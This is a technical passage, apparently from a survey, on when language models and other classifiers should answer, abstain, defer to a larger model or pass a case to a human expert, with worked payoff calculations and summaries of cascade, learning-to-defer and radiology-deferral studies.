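The harm prompt beat the cautious prompt only for DeepSeek. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble estimating the cost of an error on a single question. But neither prompt includes L, C or the threshold, so a model could estimate the harm sensibly and still choose a different cutoff from the one the payoffs imply.

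UtilityBench also replaced the bare answer-or-refuse action with scores that can rank the answers, using a subset of 3,000 questions. With the cautious prompt, confidence written by the model raised UtilityAUC by 0.029 to 0.043 in all five models tested. The 4th and 17th models in the main table are only 0.062 apart, so using confidence there could change the order considerably. Token probabilities raised UtilityAUC by 0.011 to 0.022 in two small open models, and by about 0.04 when the prompt also asked for a written confidence. Agreement between five sampled answers changed it by at most 0.002.

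The best order ranks answers by expected payoff, p − L(1 − p), which takes into account the loss L from a wrong answer, as none of these scores does. A drug dose with L = 10 that is 80% likely to be right has an expected payoff of −1.2, while a trivia answer with L = 1 and an even chance of being right has an expected payoff of 0, so the trivia answer should come first. A company could use this formula to combine its own estimates of L with the confidences.

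### What a refusal costs

Lei and colleagues recalculated the scores with values of C from 0 to 64. The ranking changed little between 0.5 and 4, noticeably at 8, and substantially from 16 up. High values of C favor models that rarely refuse, such as Sol. If errors cost 5.12 on average for both models, Sol's average payoff would exceed Gemini 3.6 Flash's when C is above about 10.

Varying C for all questions at once doesn't test the assumption that every needless refusal costs the same. Refusing a medical question can do serious harm. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had doctors rate possible actions in 100 cases that general physicians had referred to specialists. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with at most 24.6% for any AI system in their main comparison. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the systems' severe errors. More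 caution isn't always better when a wrong answer is dangerous, because refusing may be nearly as harmful. If refusing a dose question with L = 10 cost 8 instead of 2, the threshold would fall from 0.73 to 0.18.

### When half the questions have no answer

The threshold (L − C)/(1 + L) assumes that the model knows the question is answerable. If the probability of this is q, refusing earns (1 − q) − qC on average, and the threshold becomes

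t = 1 − q(1 + C)/(1 + L).

An answer can be right only if the question is answerable, so p is at most q. In UtilityBench, q is 0.5 for a model that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. With C = 2, such a model should refuse every question with L above 2, even if it knows every fact. That limit would rise to 8 if only a quarter of the questions were unanswerable, and to 56 if 5% were.

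The right share of unanswerable questions depends on the application. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found false presuppositions in 25% of questions from online forums. A help desk whose customers ask about their own orders may see far fewer. If errors again cost 5.12 on average, Sol would have a higher average payoff than Gemini 3.6 Flash when less than about 9% of the questions were unanswerable. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the benchmark's leading model, is therefore a poor choice for a service where nearly every question has an answer and errors cost no more than 5.12 on average.

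Recognizing unanswerable questions also takes a different signal from recognizing wrong answers. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained classifiers to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Classifiers based on token probabilities reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, while those based on the models' internal activations reached 0.97 to 0.99. However, a classifier that used only the words of the questions reached 0.87, because the two kinds of question came from different sources. On the CREPE questions, which all come from one forum, the activation-based classifiers reached only 0.69 to 0.73. The two halves of UtilityBench also come from different collections, so a filter trained on them could learn to recognize the source instead of the missing information.

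Wagner also tested separate thresholds for answerability and correctness on Llama-3.1-8B. Under fixed limits on both kinds of error, the two thresholds kept 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single threshold on confidence. UtilityAUC ranks responses by a single score, so a system with two signals has to combine them before the metric can reflect both.

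## Passing questions to a larger model

Instead of refusing a question, a system can pass it to a larger model, which costs more per call but is more likely to be right. In a cascade, a cheap model answers every question first, and the system uses a score to decide whether to keep that answer or pay for one from a stronger model. The last stage can also be a human expert.

Cascades were common in image recognition before researchers applied them to language models. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) noted that the prices of commercial models could differ by a factor of a hundred, and proposed a cascade that learns which models to call for which questions. It matched the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost.

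### When a second answer is worth its price

Let p₁ be the probability that the small model's answer is right, and p₂ the same probability for the large model. Let d be the extra price of calling the large model, in the same points as the payoffs, so d = 0.1 means that a call costs a tenth of what a correct answer is worth. Keeping the small model's answer earns p₁ − L(1 − p₁) on average, and deferring earns p₂ − L(1 − p₂) − d. Deferring is better when

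(1 + L)(p₂ − p₁) > d.

The gain in probability is multiplied by 1 + L because replacing a wrong answer with a right one earns 1 point and avoids losing L. The price of the small model's answer doesn't appear because the company has already paid it.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) that this rule is optimal for L = 0. They also showed that the loss from a wrong decision equals the difference between the two sides of the inequality, so mistakes matter little when the gain is close to the price.

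The next table applies the rule to three questions with L = 0 and d = 0.1.

| Question | p₁ | p₂ | Gain from deferring | Gain minus price | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | +0.50 | Defer |
| B | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.02 | −0.08 | Keep |
| C | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.15 | +0.05 | Defer |

The small model is least certain about B, yet B is the only question not worth sending. No threshold on p₁ gives the right decisions, because any threshold that sends C also sends B. The best threshold sends all three, which gains 0.47 points over sending none. Sending only A and C gains 0.55.

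If the system can also abstain, deferring has to beat a payoff of 0 as well. At L = 9 the threshold for answering is 0.9. The large model's answer to A has an expected payoff of 0 before subtracting the price, and its answer to B is far too risky to give, so the system should abstain on both. On C the large model earns 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5, or 0.4 after the price, so C is now the only question worth sending, even though it is the one on which the small model is most confident.

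A cascade can save money by abstaining before it calls the large model. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) compared this with letting only the last model abstain. On average, early abstention cut costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, but raised the abstention rate by 4.1%.

### Deferral curves

A deferral curve plots a cascade's accuracy against the share of questions it sends to the large model. To draw one, an evaluator sorts the questions by score and sends them one at a time, starting with the most uncertain. The three questions above give these expected accuracies.

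| Order of sending | None sent | One sent | Two sent | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain first (B, A, C) | 0.433 | 0.440 | 0.640 | 0.690 |
| Random | 0.433 | 0.519 | 0.604 | 0.690 |
| Largest gain first (A, C, B) | 0.433 | 0.633 | 0.683 | 0.690 |

The curve's endpoints are the accuracies of the two models, so a score can change only the part between them. Here, sending the least certain question does worse than sending one at random. The slope of the curve shows how much accuracy each further question adds. If questions are sent in order of gain, largest first, a company should keep sending them until the slope falls to d/(1 + L). If calls differ in price, or the score costs money, the horizontal axis should show total cost instead of the share of questions sent.

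A cascade can be most accurate when it passes only some questions to the larger model, because the larger model gets some questions wrong that the smaller one gets right. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, paired Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters on GSM8K. Accuracy was 37.2% when the smaller model answered every question, 52.8% when 56% of the questions went to the larger model, and 48.4% when all of them did. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the cascade consisted of models that check text for invented content. On three types of error, it did best when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of items. On another type, passing on any items lowered accuracy.

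Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for how far the deferral curve lies above the line for random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates. For two models with accuracies A₁ and A₂ it is

A₁(1 − A₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − A₂(1 − A₂)(AUROC₂ − ½).

AUROC₁ measures how well the small model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well that same confidence separates the large model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the small model's accuracy is 0.6, the large model's is 0.8, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If the confidence carries no information about whether the large model is right, AUROC₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is 7.2 percentage points. If AUROC₂ is also 0.8, because the confidence mostly reflects how hard the question is for any model, the average gain is 2.4 points.

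### When the small model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on p₁ gives the best possible deferral curve if p₁ and p₁ − p₂ put the questions in the same order. This holds if the large model is equally likely to be right on every question. Chow's rule is the special case in which the large model is always right.

They tested three situations where this condition fails. In the first, a small general image classifier could defer to a larger one trained on every dog photo in the training set but only 2% or 4% of the other photos. A confidence threshold sent the larger model difficult photos of all kinds, including many it classified poorly. A rule that compared both models' confidences did much better by sending it dog photos. When the larger model was trained on all the photos, comparing confidences hardly helped. In the second situation, the training labels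 were partly random. In the third, the test images had a different mix of classes from the training set.

Comparing both models' confidences means running both models on every input, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the gain from switching to the second model, using only the first model's output. It beat the confidence threshold in all three situations. But when the specialist had been trained on 8% of the other photos, its advantage was harder to predict, and the network learned patterns in the training data that didn't hold for new images.

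*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* points out that small and large language models tend to make errors on the same questions. This means p₂ is often low where p₁ is low. A company that still wants a simple threshold can use the method in *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026), which converts token probabilities into a calibrated error probability and then picks the cheapest threshold that meets the company's target. Kotte proves that this minimizes cost under three stated assumptions. Calibrating p₁ would not change any decision about A, B and C above, because p₁ is already exact for them and the missing information is p₂.

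### Comparing scores in the same cascade

Bouchard tested nine scores with a pool of eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on five question sets. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used a search to find the models and threshold that did best on half of the questions, then measured their accuracy on the other half. For four of the scores, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy cascades of at most two models gained over the best single model at the same budget. LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

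| Question set | Average token entropy | Least likely token | Embeddings, predicting correctness | Embeddings, predicting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 6.50 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.33 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 7.08 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 5.79 | 4.65 | 7.32 |
| Average | 5.54 | 5.04 | 4.11 | 5.58 |

The first two scores use token probabilities and need no training. The other two come from regressions on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the question and answer. One regression predicts whether the current model is right, as in *FrugalGPT*. The other predicts how much the next model would improve on the current one, which is the quantity the deferral rule requires. It gained 1.3 to 2.7 points more on every set except MMLU, but average token entropy did about as well overall without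 any labelled answers.

The best of the nine scores beat the worst by 1.3 to 2.7 points, depending on the question set. Even a cascade using the worst score beat a single model by at least 2.1 points, so using a cascade usually mattered more than the choice of score.

Bouchard also simulated scores that were equally good by the usual metric, with an AUROC of 0.9 for the current model's correctness, but differed in how strongly they reflected difficulty shared by all the models. In cascades of up to three models, making the scores reflect shared difficulty as strongly as possible reduced the gain over random deferral from 3.9 points to −1.1 on MATH, and from 3.2 to −1.8 on SimpleQA.

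With real scores, allowing a cascade a third, fourth or fifth model did not raise accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never raised it by more than 0.43 points. A cascade also incurs the small model's cost on every question, even when the large model answers. The ICML version of *Is Escalation Worth It?* reports that a lightweight router, which picks one model before any model answers, beat the best cascade on four of the five question sets.

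The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of eight methods for passing questions from small models on local devices to larger ones. Here too, trained probes and scores based on token probabilities did better than the model's stated confidence. The small models were as accurate as the large ones on the 20% of questions where the small models were most confident.

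*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) combined the small model's internal states with a prediction of the large model's confidence. This sent up to 42.5% fewer items to the large model than a threshold on the small model's highest class probability did. The tests covered only classification tasks and pairs of models from the same family.

### What the score itself costs

Bouchard left out scores based on repeated sampling because generating extra answers adds to the cost that a cascade is supposed to reduce. Pishehvar and colleagues measured this cost on GSM8K using a simplified version of semantic entropy.

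Suppose the small model generates k answers to every question, the cascade sends a share r of the questions to the large model, and one large-model answer costs as much as γ small-model answers. The cascade then costs k + rγ per question, and always using the large model costs γ. The cascade is cheaper only if

γ > k/(1 − r).

With ten samples and 56% of questions sent, the large model would have to cost about 23 times as much as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues estimate the ratio as 12 from the models' sizes, so the cascade costs 16.7 units per question and calling the large model every time costs 12. That makes the cascade 39% more expensive. (Real prices also depend on hardware and on how the operator runs the models.)

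They then varied the number of samples. "Combined" in the table means semantic entropy together with token probabilities.

| Policy | Share sent | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the large model | 100% | 48.4% | 12.0 |
| 3 samples, combined | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| 5 samples, semantic entropy | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| 5 samples, combined | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
| 10 samples, semantic entropy | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |
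| 10 samples, combined | 60% | 51.6% | 17.2 |

Five samples were enough to make the cascade cheaper and more accurate than the large model alone, and ten brought no clear improvement. The leads are small, since 3.6 points is nine questions out of 250, and the thresholds were chosen on the same questions used to measure accuracy. The large model's accuracy of 48.4% is also low for school mathematics. The experiment cut answers off at 256 tokens, which may have left some solutions unfinished.

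A cascade that costs more than the large model could still be worthwhile if it is more accurate and correct answers are valuable. In the first run, the cascade with ten samples was 4.4 points more accurate than the large model and cost 4.7 units more. At L = 0, the added accuracy justifies the added cost if a correct answer is worth more than the cost of about 107 small-model answers. Even then, five samples would be better, because they cost less and give about the same accuracy.

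Semantic entropy's advantage over token probabilities also depends on what is being predicted. Its AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was 0.871, compared with 0.647 for token probabilities. Its AUROC for detecting questions that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right was 0.734, compared with 0.648. The large model corrected only about a third of the small model's errors, and the small model's samples disagree on hard questions whether or not the large model can solve them. Deferring to the large model helps most on questions of medium difficulty, because both models solve the easy ones and neither solves the hardest. In a small trial on PopQA, both models got 72% of the questions wrong, so a document search would be more useful there than a larger model.

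Pishehvar and colleagues also warn that a score may only measure how hard a question looks. On synthetic arithmetic problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.84 and 0.83 without calling any model. On GSM8K, semantic entropy clearly beat the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, so it added information there.

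Some scores take less compute. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measures the entropy of an answer's first token, which takes only one generation. Pishehvar and colleagues looked up similar questions that both models had already answered, which reduced the cost to 6.8 units per question. But the AUROC for the small model's errors fell to 0.607, and building the collection of past questions took the equivalent of 275 large-model calls. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) checks whether several small models agree. According to Pishehvar and colleagues, this method matched the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model with 40% of the compute, but token probabilities worked better on short factual questions.

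### Calibrated scores that mix easy and hard questions

Suppose a help desk's small model assigns a confidence of 0.6 to each of 100 questions and gets 60 right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Fifty of the questions are about returns, where the model is right 90% of the time, and 50 are about a new product, where it is right 30% of the time. A larger model would be right on 90% of both kinds. At L = 0 and d = 0.1, sending all 100 questions to the larger model gains 30 points from extra correct answers and loses 10 points for sending them, a net gain of 20. Sending only the product questions gains the same 30 points and loses 5, a net gain of 25. A confidence threshold can't separate the two kinds of question, because all 100 have the same score.

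Grouping loss measures this kind of mixing. It is the average squared distance between an answer's true probability of being right and the share of right answers among all those with the same confidence. In the example, every answer is 0.3 away from the average of 0.6, so the grouping loss is 0.09. The expected Brier score splits into three parts:

miscalibration + grouping loss + average of p(1 − p).

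Here that is 0 + 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24. The last part is chance that no score could remove.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) developed the first estimator of grouping loss in *Beyond Calibration*. In *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) used the measure to study how language models' confidence errors differ between groups, such as people of different nationalities. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) shows that recalibration leaves grouping loss unchanged if it keeps different confidences different, and can increase it if it merges them, as isotonic regression often does. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) divide a user's avoidable losses into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that remains because of grouping loss.

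Nobody can observe an answer's true probability of being right, only whether it was right, so estimating the loss takes some care. Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, introduced a method that needs fewer labelled examples than earlier ones. Papernotes' machine-written summary of the paper describes the steps. The method first recalibrates the confidence and subtracts it from the outcome, 1 or 0, to get a residual for each example. A regression tree then splits the examples into groups with similar residuals, using their features or the model's internal representation of them. The average residual in each group comes from separate data. If group j has n_j of the n examples, an average residual of m_j and a variance of v_j, the estimate is

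Σ (n_j/n)(m_j² − v_j/n_j).

Subtracting v_j/n_j corrects for chance, since a small group can have a non-zero average residual even when there is no grouping loss. If the tree separated returns from product questions, the average residuals would be close to +0.3 and −0.3, which gives the correct loss of 0.09. A tree that mixed them would give a lower estimate, so the method tends to underestimate the loss when the tree groups questions poorly.

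The same averages give an estimate of excess decision risk, which is how much a user loses on one question by deciding from the confidence instead of the true probability. Adding a group's average residual to the calibrated confidence gives a corrected probability. If the confidence and the corrected probability are on the same side of the threshold t, the estimated risk is 0. Otherwise it is (1 + L) times the distance from the corrected probability to t. For example, at L = 1 and t = 0.5, a product question with a confidence of 0.6 and a corrected probability of 0.3 has an estimated risk of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is the average loss from answering instead of abstaining.

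Melo and colleagues used these estimates to build a cascade that sends the examples with the highest excess risk to a stronger model. If an outcome is mostly chance, a prediction can be uncertain but have no excess risk, and a stronger model wouldn't improve it. They tested the method on predictions about people from census data, such as whether someone has a high income. Grouping loss was lower in larger models and in those tuned to follow instructions. On the income task, according to Papernotes, a cascade of Llama 3 models was 4% more accurate than the 70-billion-parameter model alone, at about 30% of its cost. It was up to 2% more accurate than competing cascades with the same budget. Using an ordinary confidence threshold to choose which examples to send didn't work.

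The method needs labelled examples like the ones the cascade will handle, and a help desk may have few for a new product. Excess risk also compares the small model with the best possible decision rather than with the large model. On obscure questions that neither model can answer, the small model could have a high excess risk even though the large model would do no better. A cascade that deferred on excess risk alone would then run the large model without getting a better answer.

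## Passing questions to a human expert

A system can also pass a question to a person, such as an employee or a doctor. As with a larger model, deferring is worthwhile when (1 + L) times the gain in the probability of a right answer exceeds the price. That gain is harder to predict with a person. Experts make mistakes, often on different questions from the model. They can handle only a limited number of cases a day, and what the system shows them can change their judgement.

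### Spending a fixed number of reviews

Suppose a help desk's model gives 1,000 answers a day and 200 of them are wrong. An employee has time to review 100 answers and replaces each one with an answer that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the model was right.

The help desk could use either of two scores to choose the 100 answers to review. A narrow score marks 100 answers as doubtful, 60 of which are wrong, and rates the rest equally. A broad score marks 400 answers as equally doubtful, 160 of which are wrong, so the employee reviews a random 100 of those. The table shows the expected results.

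| How the help desk picks 100 answers | AUROC | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Broad score | 0.75 | 40 | 36 | 6 | 30 |
| Narrow score | 0.63 | 60 | 54 | 4 | 50 |

The net number of errors removed is

(number of reviews) × (share of reviewed answers that were wrong − reviewer's error rate).

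Reviewing answers that the model gets wrong less than 10% of the time would therefore add errors.

With 100 reviews, the narrow score removes the most errors despite its lower AUROC, because only the top of the ranking is reviewed. With 400 reviews, the broad score would remove 120 errors and the narrow one about 67. The choice of score also affects whether to hire a second reviewer. Another 100 reviews a day would remove 30 more errors with the broad score, but fewer than 6 with the narrow one. Each error removed is worth 1 + L points, so at L = 3 the extra reviews give a net gain if each one subtracts less than 1.2 points with the broad score, or 0.22 with the narrow one.

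If the employee always reviews the 100 most doubtful answers, recalibrating the score without changing the order doesn't change which answers get reviewed. Calibration helps only to decide whether the last few reviews are worth doing. The score cutoff also has to change with the workload, since 100 reviews cover a smaller share of the answers on a busy day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies how a system can learn to defer when its experts are congested.

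The example assumes that the employee is equally reliable on every answer, but questions that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. If the employee were right on only 60% of the answers that the narrow score selects, reviewing them would remove 20 errors instead of 50. The broad score would then be better if the employee were still right on 90% of the answers it selects.

### Learning where the expert is reliable

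In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to account for the expert's mistakes. The training loss is the model's own loss on cases it decides and the expert's loss on cases it passes on. Methods that train a model to abstain usually apply a fixed penalty for each abstention instead. They show that the two methods are equivalent only if the expert does equally well on every case.

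Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A model trained only to abstain would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

The researchers tested the method on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. The simulated expert had information that the model lacked, but they made it unreliable for younger defendants by flipping 30% of its predictions about them. This left the expert less accurate overall than the model. The trained system deferred to the expert more often on older defendants, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the expert alone.

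Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a training method that works with an ordinary classifier. They add one class, "defer", to the classes it can predict. For each training example the loss is

−ln q(correct class) − m ln q(defer),

where q is the probability that the classifier assigns, and m is 1 if the expert got that example right and 0 if not. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing this loss gives the best rule when reviews are free, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

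Estimating the model's and the expert's chances of being right separately, then comparing them, leads to the same rule as the amount of training data grows without bound. The joint method does better when data are scarce, partly because it trains one network instead of two. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the joint method reached 70.1% accuracy and the separate method reached 62.3%.

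Mozannar and Sontag also simulated an average person, using labels that 50 people had given to each image, who was right 95.2% of the time. The joint method reached 96.3% accuracy and deferred 48% of the images to this person, while the method that compares confidences reached 95.1% and deferred 21%. The training included no cost for human time. The joint method used about 28 more reviews per 100 images to get 1.2 more right answers, or 23 reviews for each additional right answer. At L = 0, that is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 4% of what a correct answer is worth.

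Deferral can also make a system less fair even if the expert is fair. In a test on offensive tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two rates. The simulated expert's gap was 0.03. When the system compared confidences to decide which tweets to pass on, the gap rose to 0.449. Mozannar and Sontag's method did not significantly reduce the gap.

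### Several experts

A help desk may have a choice between a larger model, a general employee and a specialist. If option j is right with probability p_j and costs d_j, the best option is the one with the highest value of

(1 + L)p_j − d_j.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses an equivalent cost, with one weight for the expert's errors and a fixed cost for each consultation. Suppose a larger model is right 80% of the time and costs 0.1 points, and a specialist is right 98% of the time and costs 2. The specialist is the better choice only if L, the cost of a wrong answer, is above about 10.6 points.

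This cost jumps whenever a decision changes, so a system can't be trained on it directly. Training instead minimizes a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Older guarantees show that minimizing the surrogate loss leads to the best decisions, but only with unlimited data and no restriction on the model. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, proves bounds for restricted families of models. If training brings the surrogate loss close to the lowest the family can achieve, the real cost is also close to its lowest, up to a correction that depends on the family.

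Mao also covers the case where the predictor is already trained and only the deferral rule must be learned. This is the usual situation for a company that buys access to a language model. The company still needs examples of how each expert performs, and these may be hard to collect if a specialist answers only a few questions a week.

### A language model cascade that ends with a person

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, put a small model, a larger model and a human expert into one cascade. If confidence in the small model's answer falls below a threshold, the question goes to the larger model. Each model also has an uncertainty limit, above which the question goes to the human expert.

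Fanconi and van der Schaar fit a calibration curve to 100 labelled answers to estimate the probability that an answer is right, and they use the standard deviation around that estimate as the uncertainty. This uncertainty is a questionable basis for deciding when to call a person. If the larger model's answer has an estimated 30% chance of being right and the estimate is quite precise, the uncertainty is low and the system gives the answer anyway.

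The main experiments use Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge cover school science, and MedQA and MedMCQA come from medical exams in the United States and India. Before adding the human expert, the researchers tested how well different confidence scores indicate when to use the larger model. They measured the accuracy gained per unit of computation and compared it with the same ratio when the large model replaces the small one on every question. The table gives the percentage change from this baseline, with standard errors, when either model judges the small model's answer using P(True).

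| Which model judges the answer | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | −4 ± 17 | −5 ± 12 | −14 ± 9 | −5 ± 9 |
| Large model | +118 ± 16 | +38 ± 14 | +6 ± 10 | −4 ± 9 |

Having the large model check an answer costs much less than having it write one, and on the science questions the check was clearly worth its cost. On the medical questions, neither model's judgement helped. An appendix gives −7 instead of +6 for MedQA, but neither figure differs clearly from zero. Averaging five judgements was usually no better than using one.

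For the full cascade, the cost to minimize is

(share answered wrongly) + 0.00001 × (computing cost) + 0.1 × (share sent to the person).

One error costs as much as ten reviews. The answer key stands in for the human expert, so the expert never makes a mistake. Under these assumptions, and ignoring computing costs, the system should pass an answer to the expert whenever it is less than 90% likely to be right.

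The thresholds start from fixed values and adjust as the system works through 1,000 questions. The baselines are the small model alone and the large model alone, each with its own threshold for passing questions to the person. The cascade had a lower total cost than both on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MedMCQA, but no clear advantage on MedQA. The comparison leaves out the simple alternative of sending every question to the person, at a cost of 0.1 each.

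The paper's formula for adjusting the thresholds also differs from the one above. It replaces the share answered wrongly with 1 minus the share that the models answer correctly. A question sent to the person then counts as an error and also incurs the charge of 0.1, for a total of 1.1. If the experiments used this formula, calling the person could never reduce the total, and the lower totals are weak evidence of how well the cascade uses human time.

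The system also learns only from questions it sends to the person, so it gets no feedback on wrong answers it gave with high confidence. Those are the kind of errors a help desk would most want to discover.

### Deferral to radiologists

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) used the recorded decisions of real clinicians. Its system, CoDoC, works with software that reads medical images rather than with a language model. CoDoC uses the software's confidence score for an image to decide whether to use the software's diagnosis or leave the case to clinicians.

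CoDoC learns when to defer to a clinician from past cases with known outcomes. At each level of the score, it estimates how often the software and the clinicians are right, then defers wherever the clinicians do better. Cancers are rare in screening, and the data used to fit the rule included only 243. With that few cancers, many cutoffs fit equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores before choosing which range of scores to defer.

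The largest test used mammograms of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with a third opinion where needed. The table gives approximate numbers of women, calculated from the published rates. CoDoC has two settings here, both of which defer to this double reading.

| Who decides | Cancers found | False alarms |
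|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 269 | 1,550 |
| Double reading | 280 | 990 |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 283 | 790 |
| CoDoC, set for more cancers found | 294 | 1,250 |

With the first setting, CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading, with fewer false alarms and about two thirds less work for radiologists. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, although the rounded rates in their table imply about 20%. The second setting finds 11 more cancers than the first but raises about 460 more false alarms, or 41 for each extra cancer. Ignoring reading workload, the second setting is better only for someone whose threshold for recalling a woman is a cancer risk of about 2.4% or less.

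Deferral doesn't help with every model. In a test on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial products. For the other two, the researchers found that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have improved results significantly. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* reports that a similar system for lung scans reduced false alarms by 11% and clinicians' work by 93% while finding the same share of cancers. Its gains also held for clinicians who were not in the training data.

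The English test used real cancer cases but simulated the deferrals. Radiologists had read the mammograms between 2012 and 2015 as part of their normal work, and CoDoC later selected which of their decisions to use. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the test scenarios as hypothetical medical settings. In actual use, radiologists would see only the cases that CoDoC deferred to them. They might read these more carefully, or tire sooner without easy cases.

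### What the reviewer sees

When CoDoC defers, clinicians judge the image without the software's opinion. A help desk is more likely to show an employee the model's draft, because editing is faster than writing an answer from scratch. This risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

In the review example, an employee who works independently on the 100 answers selected by the narrow score corrects 54 errors and spoils 4 right answers, a net reduction of 50 errors. If seeing the drafts leads the employee to approve a third of them unchecked, right and wrong alike, the net reduction falls to 33. Approving a draft unchecked sometimes keeps the employee from spoiling a right answer, but it more often leaves an error that the employee would have corrected.

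Showing the model's confidence could reduce this problem or make it worse. The employee has reason to check a draft when the figure is low, but may approve a wrong answer because its figure is high. The employee also has to know how high the figure must be before a draft is safe to send. Lin and colleagues describe a 2024 training method that addresses this by rewarding a model for the decisions readers make after seeing its expressions of doubt, rather than for the wording alone.

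The deferral experiments above can't show which effect is stronger, because the simulated experts never see the model's answer and the radiologists made their decisions before CoDoC existed. A company can find out by giving some employees the model's draft and its confidence, others only the draft, and others only the question, then comparing the groups' error rates and the time they take.

### When an agent should hand over or ask

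An agent that works through many steps also has to decide when to involve a person. Lin and colleagues argue that this decision requires estimating the advantage of intervening, not just predicting failure. The advantage is the expected utility if a person steps in now minus the expected utility if the agent carries on. For example, an agent may be as likely to open the wrong file as to email the wrong person, but intervening helps less with the file because the agent can simply close it.

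Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a customer is owed a refund, and L is 9. Paying the refund has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2. If the agent instead asks an employee who is right 95% of the time, and asking subtracts 0.5 points, the expected payoff is 0, a gain of 2 points. Once the agent has paid, the chance that the refund was wrong is still 30%, but the employee can do much less about it. If the employee can fully reverse only one wrong refund in ten, a review gains 0.3 points before the 0.5-point deduction, so it is no longer worthwhile.

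Waiting can still be useful, because a later step may show that no help is needed. The agent has to weigh that information against the risk of doing something irreversible in the meantime. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) trains a system to make this comparison for treatment decisions. It found that earlier methods accounted only for the immediate consequences of an action and so did not learn to defer in advance. *ReDAct* (2026) defers single steps of a language model agent to a larger model instead of a person.

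Asking the user a question often reduces the payoff less than handing over the task. Lin and colleagues recommend asking when the expected gain in information outweighs the burden of the interruption, an argument they base on decision theory and have not measured. Suppose a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order", and the agent thinks it is 60% likely that the customer means the newer one. At L = 9, guessing has an expected payoff of −3. Asking has a payoff of 0.9 if the interruption subtracts 0.1 and the reply identifies the order. Handing the task to an employee would subtract more, and the employee would have to ask the same question.

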